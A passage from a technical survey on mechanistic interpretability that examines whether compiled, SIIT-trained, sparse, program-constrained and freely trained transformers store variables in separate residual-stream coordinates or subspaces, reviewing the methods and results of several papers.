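The second compressed program, `sort_unique`, is Tracr's sorting program. Its compiled version stores each token's destination, called `target_pos`, as a one-hot code.

The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the compiled model's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean they point in the same direction. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to `target_pos`, which the compressed model seemed to store in a single dimension. This suggests a numerical code instead of the compiled model's one-hot code. Only W could change, but the compiler's labels no longer described how the model stored this variable.

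A test designed for the old code could miss the new one. If five equally common positions are numbered 0 to 4, a coordinate that stores the position as a number has zero correlation with the yes-or-no variable "the position is 2". The position would still have its own dimension, but someone looking for a separate coordinate for each value wouldn't find one for position 2.

### Training a new transformer to follow the program

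Compression leaves much of a compiled model's artificial structure in place, including components whose weights are all zero. In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers from random weights to follow compiled programs. Their collection has 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified algorithm for completing sentences with the name that appears only once.

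Before training, they assign each attention head or MLP that the compiled model uses to a component of the new transformer. The new model also has spare heads that the program doesn't need. The training method, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), combines three losses, each using a base input and, where needed, a source input:

- The interchange loss swaps the output of a matching component in both models, taking it from the source. It penalizes the new model if its answer differs from the compiled model's answer after the swap.
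- The strictness loss swaps the output of a component that the program doesn't use. It penalizes the new model if its answer is no longer correct for the base.
- The behavior loss penalizes wrong answers when there is no swap.

A model trained without the strictness loss can pass the interchange test while also using components outside the intended circuit. Suppose the program outputs 3x + 2 and one component computes it. A second component could add x² to the output and a third could subtract it. These two cancel, so the output is still correct and swapping the first component works, but swapping the second alone gives the wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained without the strictness loss often did depend on such outside components.

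Sixteen of the Tracr-based models were evaluated in detail. Each was trained until, on validation data, it had 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) and swapping its unused components never changed its answers.

Models retrained with SIIT resemble normally trained ones more than compiled Tracr models do. For the `frac_prevs` task, Gupta and colleagues compared the weights in the first MLP's output matrix with those of a normally trained transformer. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions, which is 0 when they match, was 0.16 for the SIIT model and 6.87 for the Tracr model. They also ran ACDC, an automated method for finding the components a model needs, and measured accuracy after removing the components it rejected. Across several ACDC settings, the average correlation with the accuracies of normally trained models was 0.80 for SIIT models and 0.57 for Tracr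 models.

Neither comparison tests the layout of the residual stream. Rotating a Tracr model's residual stream would be enough to make its weight distribution look more natural, even though every variable would still have its own subspace. In `frac_prevs`, for example, each neuron in the first MLP writes to a single coordinate, and a random rotation would spread that weight over all 14.

SIIT also doesn't favor storing variables in separate residual-stream coordinates, because the rotation symmetry of transformers leaves all three of its losses unchanged.

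Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) determines which head or MLP computes a variable, but not which dimensions hold it, and it doesn't require variables to occupy orthogonal subspaces. Suppose one head writes variable a along (1, 0) and another writes variable b along (1, 1)/√2. Swapping the first head's output changes only a, because the swap happens before the two outputs are added together in the residual stream. Later layers can recover both variables with suitable weights, so this model could reach 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) even though the directions overlap.

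Gupta and colleagues did not examine how their models represented the variables. They explained that each model performs only one task and has too few features to show superposition. Even with few features, they could have tested whether each variable has its own coordinates. For future work, they suggest applying SIIT to subspaces, which would create models for testing distributed alignment search (DAS).

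In one check, setting an unused component's output to zero changed the answer of the `frac_prevs` model by at least 0.05 on up to 43% of inputs. Replacing the output with the same component's output from another input did so on at most 9%. The strictness loss allows an unused component to add a constant, which zeroing removes but swapping leaves unchanged. A search that sets dimensions to zero could therefore flag some that hold no variable.

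In a follow-up, *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained models in which several circuits share one MLP, hoping to produce neurons that respond to unrelated variables. They could have forced this by assigning variables to overlapping subspaces, but they left the subspaces unconstrained because they wanted such neurons to arise from training. They released the models without testing whether any had appeared.

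### Many versions of one program

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six programs that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list, and two look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements. For each program, they used SIIT to train 100 transformers that implement it, with between two and six layers and residual streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. All 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

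Sun and Toneva then tested whether a linear map could turn one model's internal vectors into another's. Their score, congruity, depends on how often a model is closer to another version of its own program than to a version of a different program. The score is 1 if this happens about half the time, which means the two programs are indistinguishable by this measure, and 0 if it always happens.

Models of the same program had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting programs and the other two programs. The program therefore has a recognizable effect on the internal vectors, even when the models differ greatly in width and depth.

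However, a linear map can also turn the plain layout (a, b) into the overlapping layout (a + b, b), so two models could have perfect congruity even if only one gives each variable its own coordinate. High congruity suggests that models trained on one program make similar information available linearly, but it is weak evidence of where they store that information.

### Putting a compiled stream inside a language model

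SIIT constrains components and ignores the stream. Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, constrained the stream directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large, a pretrained language model, so that a linear map P could turn its residual stream into that of a compiled model. Their loss has three equally weighted parts:

- L_CE is the cross-entropy on the task's answers.
- L_ALG measures the mismatch between the two streams. With hᵢ for GPT-2's stream after layer i and cᵢ for the compiled model's, it is the average over layers of 1 − cos(Phᵢ, cᵢ).
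- L_KL keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text close to the original ones.

After the last layer covered by L_ALG, one more constraint keeps the part of the residual stream in the subspace read by P and replaces the rest with the corresponding part from another example in the batch. To get the right answer reliably, the model has to use information inside the subspace.

The three tasks were counting the letter x, adding numbers, and Shuffle-Dyck, which means checking whether each type of bracket balances when the other types are ignored. For example, "[(])" is valid. Vergara-Browne and Soto compared their method with fine-tuning that used only L_CE and L_KL.

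On ordinary test examples, the injected models scored 99.9% on brackets, 99.2% on counting and 95.0% on addition, each slightly below the fine-tuned models. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by less than 0.5% on unrelated text. The harder tests in the table used inputs unlike those in training.

| Test | Can the compiled program solve it? | Injected model | Fine-tuned model |
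|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets: one bracket missing at the end | Yes | 96.6% | 75.3% |
| Brackets: up to three times the length | No | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Brackets: a new type of bracket | No | 99.1% | 84.3% |
| Addition: carries through every digit | Yes | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition: four-digit numbers | No | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Addition: decimals | No | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Counting: only x's | Yes | 21.9% | 33.3% |
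| Counting: up to three times the length | No | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Counting: every y replaced by z | Yes | 4.6% | 3.0% |

If the injected models ran the compiled programs, they would do well wherever the programs do. But they usually failed on carries and on both counting tests that the compiled program can solve. They did better on brackets, but they also beat fine-tuning on inputs that the compiled program can't handle, so the improvement isn't clear evidence that the model runs the program. Vergara-Browne and Soto acknowledge that the model seems to stop representing the program's variables on inputs far from the training data.

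Within the training distribution, they could read the program's variables from the stream by applying P to the vector at each token and, for each variable, taking the value with the largest coordinate. In the example "[(])", the decoded count of open round brackets was 1 after "(", still 1 after "]", and 0 after ")". The example is an easy test for many of the other variables, though, because 18 of the 30 decoded variables had the same value at every token.

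Vergara-Browne and Soto added noise to the stream in the bracket task to check whether the model used this information. Noise in the subspace that encodes the program's final variables reduced accuracy more than equally strong noise in the same number of random directions. This is evidence that the subspace matters, but training had made the result likely, because the model had learned to answer with everything outside P's subspace scrambled. The noise also affected many dimensions at once, so the test doesn't show that the answer depends on any particular count. Swapping one decoded count between two inputs would be a stronger test.

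A good fit for P also doesn't show that each variable has its own subspace in GPT-2. If GPT-2 used the overlapping layout, P could still recover both variables exactly, making L_ALG 0. The compiled model's coordinates label the output of P, not directions in GPT-2's residual stream.

### Compiled and freely trained models of the same program

No published study seems to have applied the same localization measure, such as a coordinate mask, DAS or a rotation test, to both a compiled model and a freely trained model of the same program. The closest comparison, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), estimates how many features a model effectively represents but doesn't locate them. It uses sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions, on compiled Tracr models, compressed versions of them, and transformers of matching architecture trained from scratch.

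On sequence reversal, compiled models and models trained from scratch both converged to 12 effective features, although the original compiled stream has 45 dimensions. On sorting, both converged to 10. When compression left the stream with fewer dimensions than that number of features, the number of effective features fell with the width, and performance eventually collapsed. The models never represented more effective features than they had dimensions, even though the compression included a ReLU, which can remove small amounts of interference.

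The count of 12 fits the idea that a small algorithmic task creates little pressure for a model to overlap its variables, and it suggests that compiled models use far more dimensions than their tasks require. But the count would be the same whether the model used 12 separate coordinates or a 12-dimensional subspace at any angle to the coordinate axes. It also doesn't establish that the two kinds of model have the same 12 features.

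In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) tested specific directions, but only in compiled transformers that detect an "a" followed immediately by a "b". For four intermediate results, he tried to reproduce the effect of deleting two directions named by the compiler by slightly changing the strength of the stream along a candidate pair of directions. Using the deleted pair itself as the candidate left essentially no error on held-out sequences. The relative error was at least 0.67 for other named pairs, and between 0.009 and 0.058 for the best of 500 random pairs.

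When Lžičař also allowed the two directions within a pair to mix, the method could no longer single out the compiler's pair in three of the four cases. At the programs' final outputs, all the random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair even without mixing. The paper's trained networks are MLPs that perform modular addition, so they can't serve as a comparison for these transformers.

Work in the opposite direction, from trained weights back to programs, avoids assigning meanings to coordinates. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) extracts programs from normally trained transformers. It objects to earlier translations into logic, which usually produced one formula for each dimension of the residual stream, because single dimensions are not generally interpretable. Its own programs represent the model's reading and writing operations as matrices,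 so their length doesn't depend on the width of the stream. The objection is a reason for this design, not a measurement of how the trained models store their variables.

Gupta and colleagues have compiled, SIIT-trained and normally trained models for some of the same tasks, so a direct comparison should be feasible. But a normally trained model may not compute the program's variables. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) constructs weights by hand for a counting task and finds that they don't correspond one-to-one with learned weights, although both solve the task perfectly. In `frac_prevs`, an attention head could average `tokens:x` directly, without computing `is_x`. A search for the coordinates of `is_x` would then find only the token code, so a fair comparison requires first establishing which variables both models use.

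## Models trained under constraints that favour separate dimensions

Compiling a program into a transformer fixes both the variables and where they are stored. Several groups have instead trained networks that learn their own variables, restricting only how the network stores or reads them. Some of these restrictions guarantee that different components write to different coordinates, while others only favour this.

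### Transformer Programs

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer that can be converted into a Python program after training. Its residual stream is divided into named slots, which are similar to Tracr's reserved subspaces and use the same encodings, so a categorical variable with k possible values takes k coordinates.

An attention head can read only one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. With m categorical variables in the stream, each reading matrix is a stack of m blocks:

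W = [π₁I; π₂I; …; π_mI]

Here I is the k × k identity matrix, exactly one of the πs is 1, and the rest are 0. The head writes its result to k new coordinates at the end of the stream, so the result can't overlap anything already there. A model that starts with a token slot and a position slot and has L layers of H such heads ends up with (2 + LH)k coordinates.

Each head also learns a table that pairs every query value with one key value. The head attends to the nearest position with the matching key, or to the first token if none matches. Other heads count matching positions, and the MLPs act as lookup tables with two input variables.

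In the simplest example, the model reads alternating letters and numbers, such as "a1b2b2a", and has to predict the number that followed the last letter earlier in the sequence, here 1. The model has two layers with one head each, and its residual stream has 40 coordinates, divided into four slots of k = 10. After training, the first head copies the previous token into the third slot. The second head attends to a position where the third slot matches the current letter and copies the number there into the fourth slot. The model was right on every held-out sequence. The designers fixed the coordinates of the third slot, but training determined that it would hold the previous token.

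Gradient descent can't directly adjust an all-or-nothing choice, so Friedman and colleagues trained a probability distribution over the options. They sampled from it with the Gumbel-softmax method, which gives a weighted mixture of options at high temperatures and almost a single option at low ones. They lowered the temperature from 3.0 to 0.01 during training, then kept the most likely option for each choice and translated the resulting model into Python.

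On short inputs, the best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of seven algorithmic tasks, including sorting, reversal and bracket matching. The lowest score was 75.7%, for listing tokens in order of frequency. Standard transformers did better on most of these tasks. When Friedman and colleagues increased the vocabulary and the maximum length from 8 to 16, the gap between the two kinds of model exceeded 50 percentage points in the hardest setting.

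The results on language tasks were closer. The table gives F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for finding names and accuracy for the other tasks.

| Task | Baseline using individual words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names of people, places and organizations | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Classifying questions | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Judging movie reviews | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
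| Telling subjective from objective sentences | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Classifying news by topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

The two transformers tie on movie reviews and subjective sentences, but a baseline that only counts words does about as well as either, so these results provide little evidence about storing variables.

A follow-up experiment on reversal suggests that the slots could hold a correct solution and that the main difficulty was learning which ones to read. A two-layer program can solve the task by finding the input's length, subtracting the current position and fetching the token at the resulting position. Training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy on inputs of up to 16 tokens. Friedman and colleagues then set the heads' input variables and matching tables by hand, along with the MLP's input variables, and trained the rest. Accuracy rose to 99.9% in two runs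 and 81% in a third. When the second head's input variables also had to be learned, accuracy was between 14% and 20%.

The learned programs also used different variables from those a person would choose. In one sorting program, a first-layer head attends to a 1 if the current position is near the start and to a 4 if it is further along. The head's output has its own coordinates, but searching them for the target position, a variable in Tracr's sorting program, could turn up nothing.

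### When the choices become discrete

In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) scored three versions of these models separately: the soft model, which can still mix options; the hard model, which commits to one option per choice; and the extracted Python program. They also measured how often the whole answer was correct. The table shows the best of 240 baseline models for each task.

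| Task | Correct tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Matching two types of bracket | 99.35% | 95.75% |
| Addition with position hints | 91.52% | 39.66% |
| Ranking by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% |

Changes to the training data and model size raised accuracy on addition to 76.30%, but the soft and discrete versions could still disagree widely. In one run, the soft model got 90.50% of additions fully right after 71 epochs (passes through the training data). The program extracted at that point scored 14.16%, even though its score counted only the answer digits. The same run ended at 56.12% after 500 epochs. On the double histogram task, all five soft models exceeded 99.89% at their peak, but the final programs scored 32%, 77%, 92%, 97% and 100%.

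Lee and colleagues explain that a soft head can average several input variables, and that later computations may stop working once the head is restricted to one. Suppose a head reads the token with weight 0.6 and the position with weight 0.4. If it attends to token 3 at position 5, its output slot holds 0.6 in the third coordinate and 0.4 in the fifth. The two variables share the same coordinates, but later layers can tell them apart by the size of the entries. Once the head reads only the token, the slot no longer contains the position.

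Giving each component's output a separate slot therefore doesn't guarantee a separate slot for each variable. However, the high temperature at the start of training encourages mixtures, so the soft models' success isn't clear evidence that gradient descent tends towards them.

Even in a discrete program, the output can depend on a variable in an unexpected way. One program for the histogram task, which involves counting how often each value occurs, got every sampled test sequence right but failed on a sequence of seven 4s. It stored the correct count, 7, at every position but output 6, because 7 had never appeared as an answer in training. After Lee and colleagues added more examples with high counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

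For this input, one of the retrained programs stores the count, 7, and the sum of the counts at the matching positions, 49. The answer is the option with the highest total score.

| Contribution to the score | Answer 6 | Answer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Count (7) | 8.8 | −7.0 |
| Sum of counts (49) | 102.8 | 192.6 |
| Everything else | −57.2 | −117.8 |
| Total | 54.4 | 67.8 |

The count has its own coordinate, but that coordinate's direct contribution to the final scores favors the wrong answer. Changing the coordinate from 7 to 6 just before the final scores are computed would increase answer 7's lead over answer 6 from 13.4 to about 15.6. An interchange intervention at that point could therefore fail even though the coordinate holds exactly the variable it is labeled with.

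### Concatenating outputs instead of adding them

A disentangled transformer restricts only writing to the residual stream, whereas Transformer Programs also restrict reading from it. Each disentangled layer appends its output to the stream x, giving [x, F(x)], instead of adding it to give x + F(x) as an ordinary layer does. Nichani, Damian and Lee introduced the design and proved that it can express the same functions as an ordinary transformer.

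In *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models*, Alur, Hays and colleagues (2025) used this architecture to study how a model can undo a shuffle. The first ten input positions describe the shuffle, and the next ten hold the shuffled rows of a table. Line i of the description gives the original place of shuffled row i. For example, if line 4 contains 2, the fourth shuffled row was originally the second.

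The researchers proved that the task is impossible when each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. They also proved by construction that two attention layers are enough to solve it without that restriction. A model trained without the restriction solved the task almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.00015, compared with about 2.5 for random guessing. But it learned a different solution from the one in the proof.

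In the proof, the first layer copies each line of the description to the position of the matching shuffled row. The second layer then recovers the second original row, for example, by finding the position where the copied line contains 2 and retrieving the row stored there. In the learned solution, the first layer copies the shuffled rows to the positions that hold the description, and the second layer retrieves those copies.

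The residual stream has 30 coordinates at the input, 60 after the first layer and 120 after the second. The published matrices show where each solution stores its results.

| | Construction in the proof | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the first layer copies into coordinates 31–40 | Description of the shuffle | Shuffled rows |
| Positions that receive the useful copies | Those of the shuffled rows | Those of the description |
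| Coordinates that hold the final answer | 61–70 | 91–100 |

Unlike the solution in the proof, the learned model doesn't store the copied description at the shuffled rows. Both solutions are correct, though, and both keep their variables in separate blocks. This separation comes mostly from the architecture, because its attention heads copy vectors without first multiplying them by a learned matrix and so can't rotate the contents of a block.

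Concatenation also becomes expensive quickly, because each layer doubles the width. Twenty layers would turn 30 coordinates into about 31 million.

In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026), Kerce and Fox tested a less extreme separation in language models with 29 million parameters. Attention updates one part of the stream, and the MLPs update another. Validation loss was 8% higher than in an ordinary dense model when the attention heads were fully independent, and 2.5% higher when limited mixing between heads was allowed. This design separates information by the type of component that writes it, so different variables can still overlap within each part.

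### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. They set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step, but did not assign any slots. They reduced the number of nonzero weights gradually during the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero where layers read from and write to the residual stream.

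These limits break the rotation symmetry of ordinary transformers, because rotating a matrix made mostly of zeros usually fills it with nonzero entries. The best axes depend on what a neuron reads. In the earlier two-variable example, a alone is simplest to read in the plain layout, while a + b is simplest to read in the rotated one. Sparse weights therefore favor axes that match the quantities the layers read and write most often, which may not be the variables a programmer would name.

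For example, one learned circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP writes to two coordinates, which Gao and colleagues call residual channels. Channel 985 is positive for both kinds of opening quote, while channel 460 is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses channel 985 to find the opening quote and channel 460 to copy its type.

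Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. Each opening bracket writes to three channels. An attention head sums these signals, averages them over the preceding text and writes the result to channel 1249. A second head compares this value with a threshold to determine whether the list needs one closing bracket or two.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the name to the position of the assigned value, either `set()` or an empty string. When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it with the copy and retrieves the type.

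| Task | Channels named in the circuit | Nonzero weights connecting them to the network |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | Two residual channels, plus one query/key and one value channel in an attention head | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Nesting depth | Three residual channels for brackets, one for depth and one for "nested", plus channels in two attention heads | 283 for the six main channels |
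| Type of a variable | Four query/key and three value channels in two attention heads | 100 |

The first two circuits are evidence that training can place a variable in a single residual-stream coordinate when the weights are sparse. The third is weaker evidence because its named channels are inside attention heads. Gao and colleagues chose these three tasks from a set of 20 because the circuits looked simple, and they removed some components by hand. In more complex tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

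### Tests of the sparse circuits

To find each circuit, Gao and colleagues learned a mask over individual neurons, attention channels, and the coordinates that layers read and write. They froze everything outside the mask at its average activation on the training data and looked for the smallest mask that kept the task loss at 0.15. When they instead froze only the circuit, performance dropped severely, so by this measure the circuits were both sufficient and necessary for the task.

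Freezing a coordinate at its average shows that the coordinate matters, but does not identify the variable it holds. Long lists provide a more specific test of the nesting circuit, because they should dilute the value in channel 1249 if it stores an average over the preceding text. As predicted, the full model started closing long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and these errors tracked the channel's activation. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests that those models use an average too, but does not show where they store it.

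Layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, which could mean that the channel also holds a second variable. To check, Gao and colleagues replaced layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's. On ordinary code, this raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they removed the contribution. Layer 3 therefore seems mostly to amplify the existing value. In the string circuit, however, some nodes had additional meanings outside the task.

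The circuits did not consistently pass the strictest test that Gao and colleagues considered, which requires that swapping any two activations that supposedly mean the same thing doesn't hurt performance. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits don't match the model's computations. This makes the circuit diagrams less reliable evidence of where the model represents variables, even if individual channels respond to clear concepts.

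In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single MLP weights, each of which connects one residual-stream coordinate to one neuron. Without choosing a task first, they set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed only if it also worked on several new samples of text.

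| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. About a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights had a reliable rule. Sparsity makes individual connections easier to describe, but most of the remaining connections have no short description that works throughout the training data.

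### Comparisons with dense models

At the same training loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. The masks could select only native coordinates, so a dense model's circuits would also have to be large if each variable had its own subspace at an arbitrary angle to those coordinates. The size difference therefore doesn't show that dense models store variables in overlapping directions. The test of single weights has the same limitation. A fairer comparison would also mask dense models in a learned rotated basis, as distributed alignment search does for a single variable.

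Gao and colleagues connected sparse and dense models more directly by training a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its stream and that of an existing dense model. They changed the sparse model's channel for quote type and used a bridge to translate the change into the dense model's stream. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A variable in one sparse coordinate can therefore correspond to a direction that affects a dense model. However, they had trained the two models to match, and they didn't test whether the direction was orthogonal to those of other variables.

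It is also unclear how often sparse and dense models use the same mechanism. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one architecture to predict steps in formal proofs. They compared circuits, or groups of connections, in the dense version and a version with 75% of its weights set to zero. The circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than random ones. The sets of important attention heads overlapped much more, but this overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random.

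Sparse MLP activations don't produce separate dimensions in the residual stream. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model with 8,192 neurons in each MLP, only eight of which could be active at once. Short descriptions predicted when a neuron would be active with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% in a dense model with the same loss. But the residual stream has only 256 dimensions, so a layer's 8,192 neurons can't all write in mutually orthogonal directions, even if their roles are clear and separate.

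### What the extra cost pays for

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues attribute part of this difference to neurons that stop working during training, an inefficient search for which weights to keep, and hardware designed for dense matrices. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved its ability and interpretability. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters was still difficult in late 2026.

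The extra size or weaker performance of these models comes from their other restrictions, such as zero weights in sparse models, discrete choices in Transformer Programs and ever wider streams in disentangled transformers, rather than from giving variables their own coordinates. If an ordinary model already stored each variable in its own subspace, rotating the residual stream could align those subspaces with the coordinates without changing the model's size or behavior.

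Sparse models perform worse than dense models of the same size, which suggests that dense models aren't just sparse models in a rotated basis. If they were, sparse models of the same size should be able to match them, unless training fails to find the right weights. But dense models could still keep their variables in orthogonal subspaces and use many weights to compute one variable from another. Ordinary training has none of the constraints in this section, so the layouts it favors have to be measured in models trained without them.

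## How freely trained small transformers store variables

Small transformers trained on a single artificial task show most clearly what ordinary training does. Researchers choose the task, so they know which variables a sensible program would compute. The residual stream usually has far more dimensions than those variables need. Training rewards only correct predictions, so the model can arrange its variables in any way that produces them.

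### Names and numbers in a model that follows assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer to find the value of a variable in a short program. Each program has 16 assignments, such as b = 8 or q = b, and a last line naming the variable to evaluate. The variable names are the 26 letters and the values are the digits 0 to 9. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, the value of z is 8, which takes three steps to find. These chains of assignments can be up to four steps long. The other lines form distractor chains, some of which branch off the chain that leads to the answer.

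The model has 12 layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream, and it answered more than 99.9% of unseen programs correctly. Its accuracy rose in two jumps. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit and was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then climbed to 56% as the model guessed the digit on the first line, or the one on the second line if there was one. These guesses are often right because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. The second jump began around step 14,000 and took accuracy above 99%, as the model learned to follow chains of any length. Training from five other random starting points produced the same three phases.

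To trace how the fully trained model finds an answer, Wu, Geiger and Millière swapped residual-stream vectors between a program and a copy with a different digit at the start of the chain. In the example above, the digit moves from the 8 in b = 8 to the b in q = b, then to the q in z = q, and finally to the query, mostly in layers 6 to 11. The model also still uses its old guess. When the answer is on the first line, the model usually copies it straight to the end of the program in its earliest layers.

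One attention head in layer 8 handles both the second and the third step of a chain. A head applies the same weights at every position, so the digit probably lies along similar directions at both steps. This resembles a compiled model with one field for a name and one for a value at every position, rather than a table with a separate field for each of the 26 names.

Wu and colleagues also looked for such a table directly, by training linear probes to decode the current value of every name at the end of each line. Probes at the best layer decoded the right value for 31% of the assigned names and the complete table for 9% of lines. The residual stream has 512 dimensions, more than the 286 needed for a one-hot table of 26 names with 11 options each (ten digits and "unassigned"), so lack of space doesn't explain the result. A search for dimensions that hold "the value of z" throughout a program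 would probably fail in this model, even though the model reliably computes that value when queried.

### Testing the name and number subspaces

Wu and colleagues next looked for the directions that hold the number and the name at the right-hand side of each assignment in the chain. They reduced the 512-dimensional vectors to 256 principal components, then trained two L1-penalized classifiers on these components, one to predict the number and one to predict the name that the line defines. The penalty selected 10 components for numbers and 26 for names.

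Swapping only the ten number components in the stream entering layer 6 had the intended effect in 92.17% of cases, so about 2% of the stream's dimensions are enough to control the number in most programs. Swapping the 26 name components succeeded in 87.08% of cases.

It is less clear whether those dimensions encode only the number. Principal components are orthogonal to each other, so the two sets span orthogonal subspaces by construction unless they share a component. Each pair of programs also seems to have differed only in the quantity being tested. If the name was the same in both programs, a number swap could succeed even if the same ten components also encoded part of the name.

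The component counts of 10 and 26 match the numbers of digits and letters, as they would if each value had its own direction. But the classifiers had 10 and 26 classes to distinguish, so they could have used about one component per class even if the values were encoded another way.

Each principal component can mix all 512 coordinates, so this experiment can't show whether names and numbers have their own coordinates.

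### Five processes, ten dimensions

The most direct evidence for orthogonal subspaces comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated training data from five random processes running side by side. At each step, three of the processes each emit one of three symbols, and the other two each emit one of four. The model receives each combination as a single token, one of 3³ × 4² = 432, with no indication that the token has parts.

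To predict the next token well, a model has to keep a running estimate of the state of each process. The first three processes have three hidden states each, so each estimate is three probabilities that add up to 1 and can vary in two dimensions. The other two processes have a different mathematical form, but their estimates also vary in two dimensions. Storing the five estimates separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while storing one joint estimate over all combinations of states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

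A smaller case shows what separate storage can lose. Suppose two processes have two states each, and p and q are the probabilities that each is in its first state. The joint estimate has four entries, which vary in three dimensions because they sum to 1. If the processes are independent, the entries are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q), so p and q determine all four. But suppose the two processes are always in the same state, with both states equally likely. Then p and q are both 1/2, as they would be for two independent coin flips, so the separate estimates don't show that the processes are linked.

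Storing independent processes separately loses no information, and the transformer learned to store them this way. Linear regression recovered all five estimates from the residual stream after the last layer. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance there fell from about 100 before training to 11 after. By the same measure, separate storage would need 10 dimensions and joint storage would need 135. Joint storage uses 242 dimensions in total, but many of them vary very little.

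The main model's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few to match the joint prediction even if training had favored it. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained wider models, with up to 480 dimensions, which had ample room for the joint estimate. These models also converged on separate storage, as did models trained on longer sequences.

### Are the five subspaces orthogonal?

To find the subspace for one process, Shai and colleagues varied that process's symbols while holding the symbols of the other four fixed. For each fixed setting, they subtracted the average vector. They then pooled the results over many settings and took the leading principal components. They compared the resulting five subspaces in two ways.

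The first test was to count dimensions. The processes needed 14 dimensions in total when counted one at a time, and 12 when their data were pooled. Before training, the separate total was far larger than the pooled one. Shai and colleagues interpret the near match as approximate orthogonality, but matching totals show only that the subspaces don't share directions. The overlapping layout from earlier, (a + b, b), would pass this test because each variable takes up one dimension and together they take up two, even though their directions are 45 degrees apart.

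The second comparison does measure angles. For subspaces A and B, where the smaller has k dimensions,

overlap(A, B) = (σ₁² + … + σ_k²)/k

Each σ is the cosine of a principal angle between the two subspaces. The overlap is 0 if they are orthogonal and 1 if the larger contains the smaller. The layout (a + b, b) has an overlap of 1/2. In all ten pairs of processes, the overlap computed from each process's first two components fell markedly during training. It did not fall in the same way for later components, which carry little of the variance. Each estimate needs exactly two components, and the first two were enough to recover most of its geometry.

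Two randomly chosen planes in a 120-dimensional space overlap by 2/120 on average, or about 0.017. Once training has confined each estimate to a plane, the planes would therefore be almost orthogonal even if training did nothing to separate them. The small number of dimensions each estimate occupies is stronger evidence of separate storage than the low overlap is. Both results fit the toy models of superposition, which gave dense features orthogonal dimensions, because these estimates matter at every token and so are dense.

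Within a plane, the vectors for different contexts are generally not orthogonal. Contexts that lead to similar predictions have similar vectors. This overlap is between values of one variable, as in the compact codes of hand-constructed models.

### When separate storage loses information

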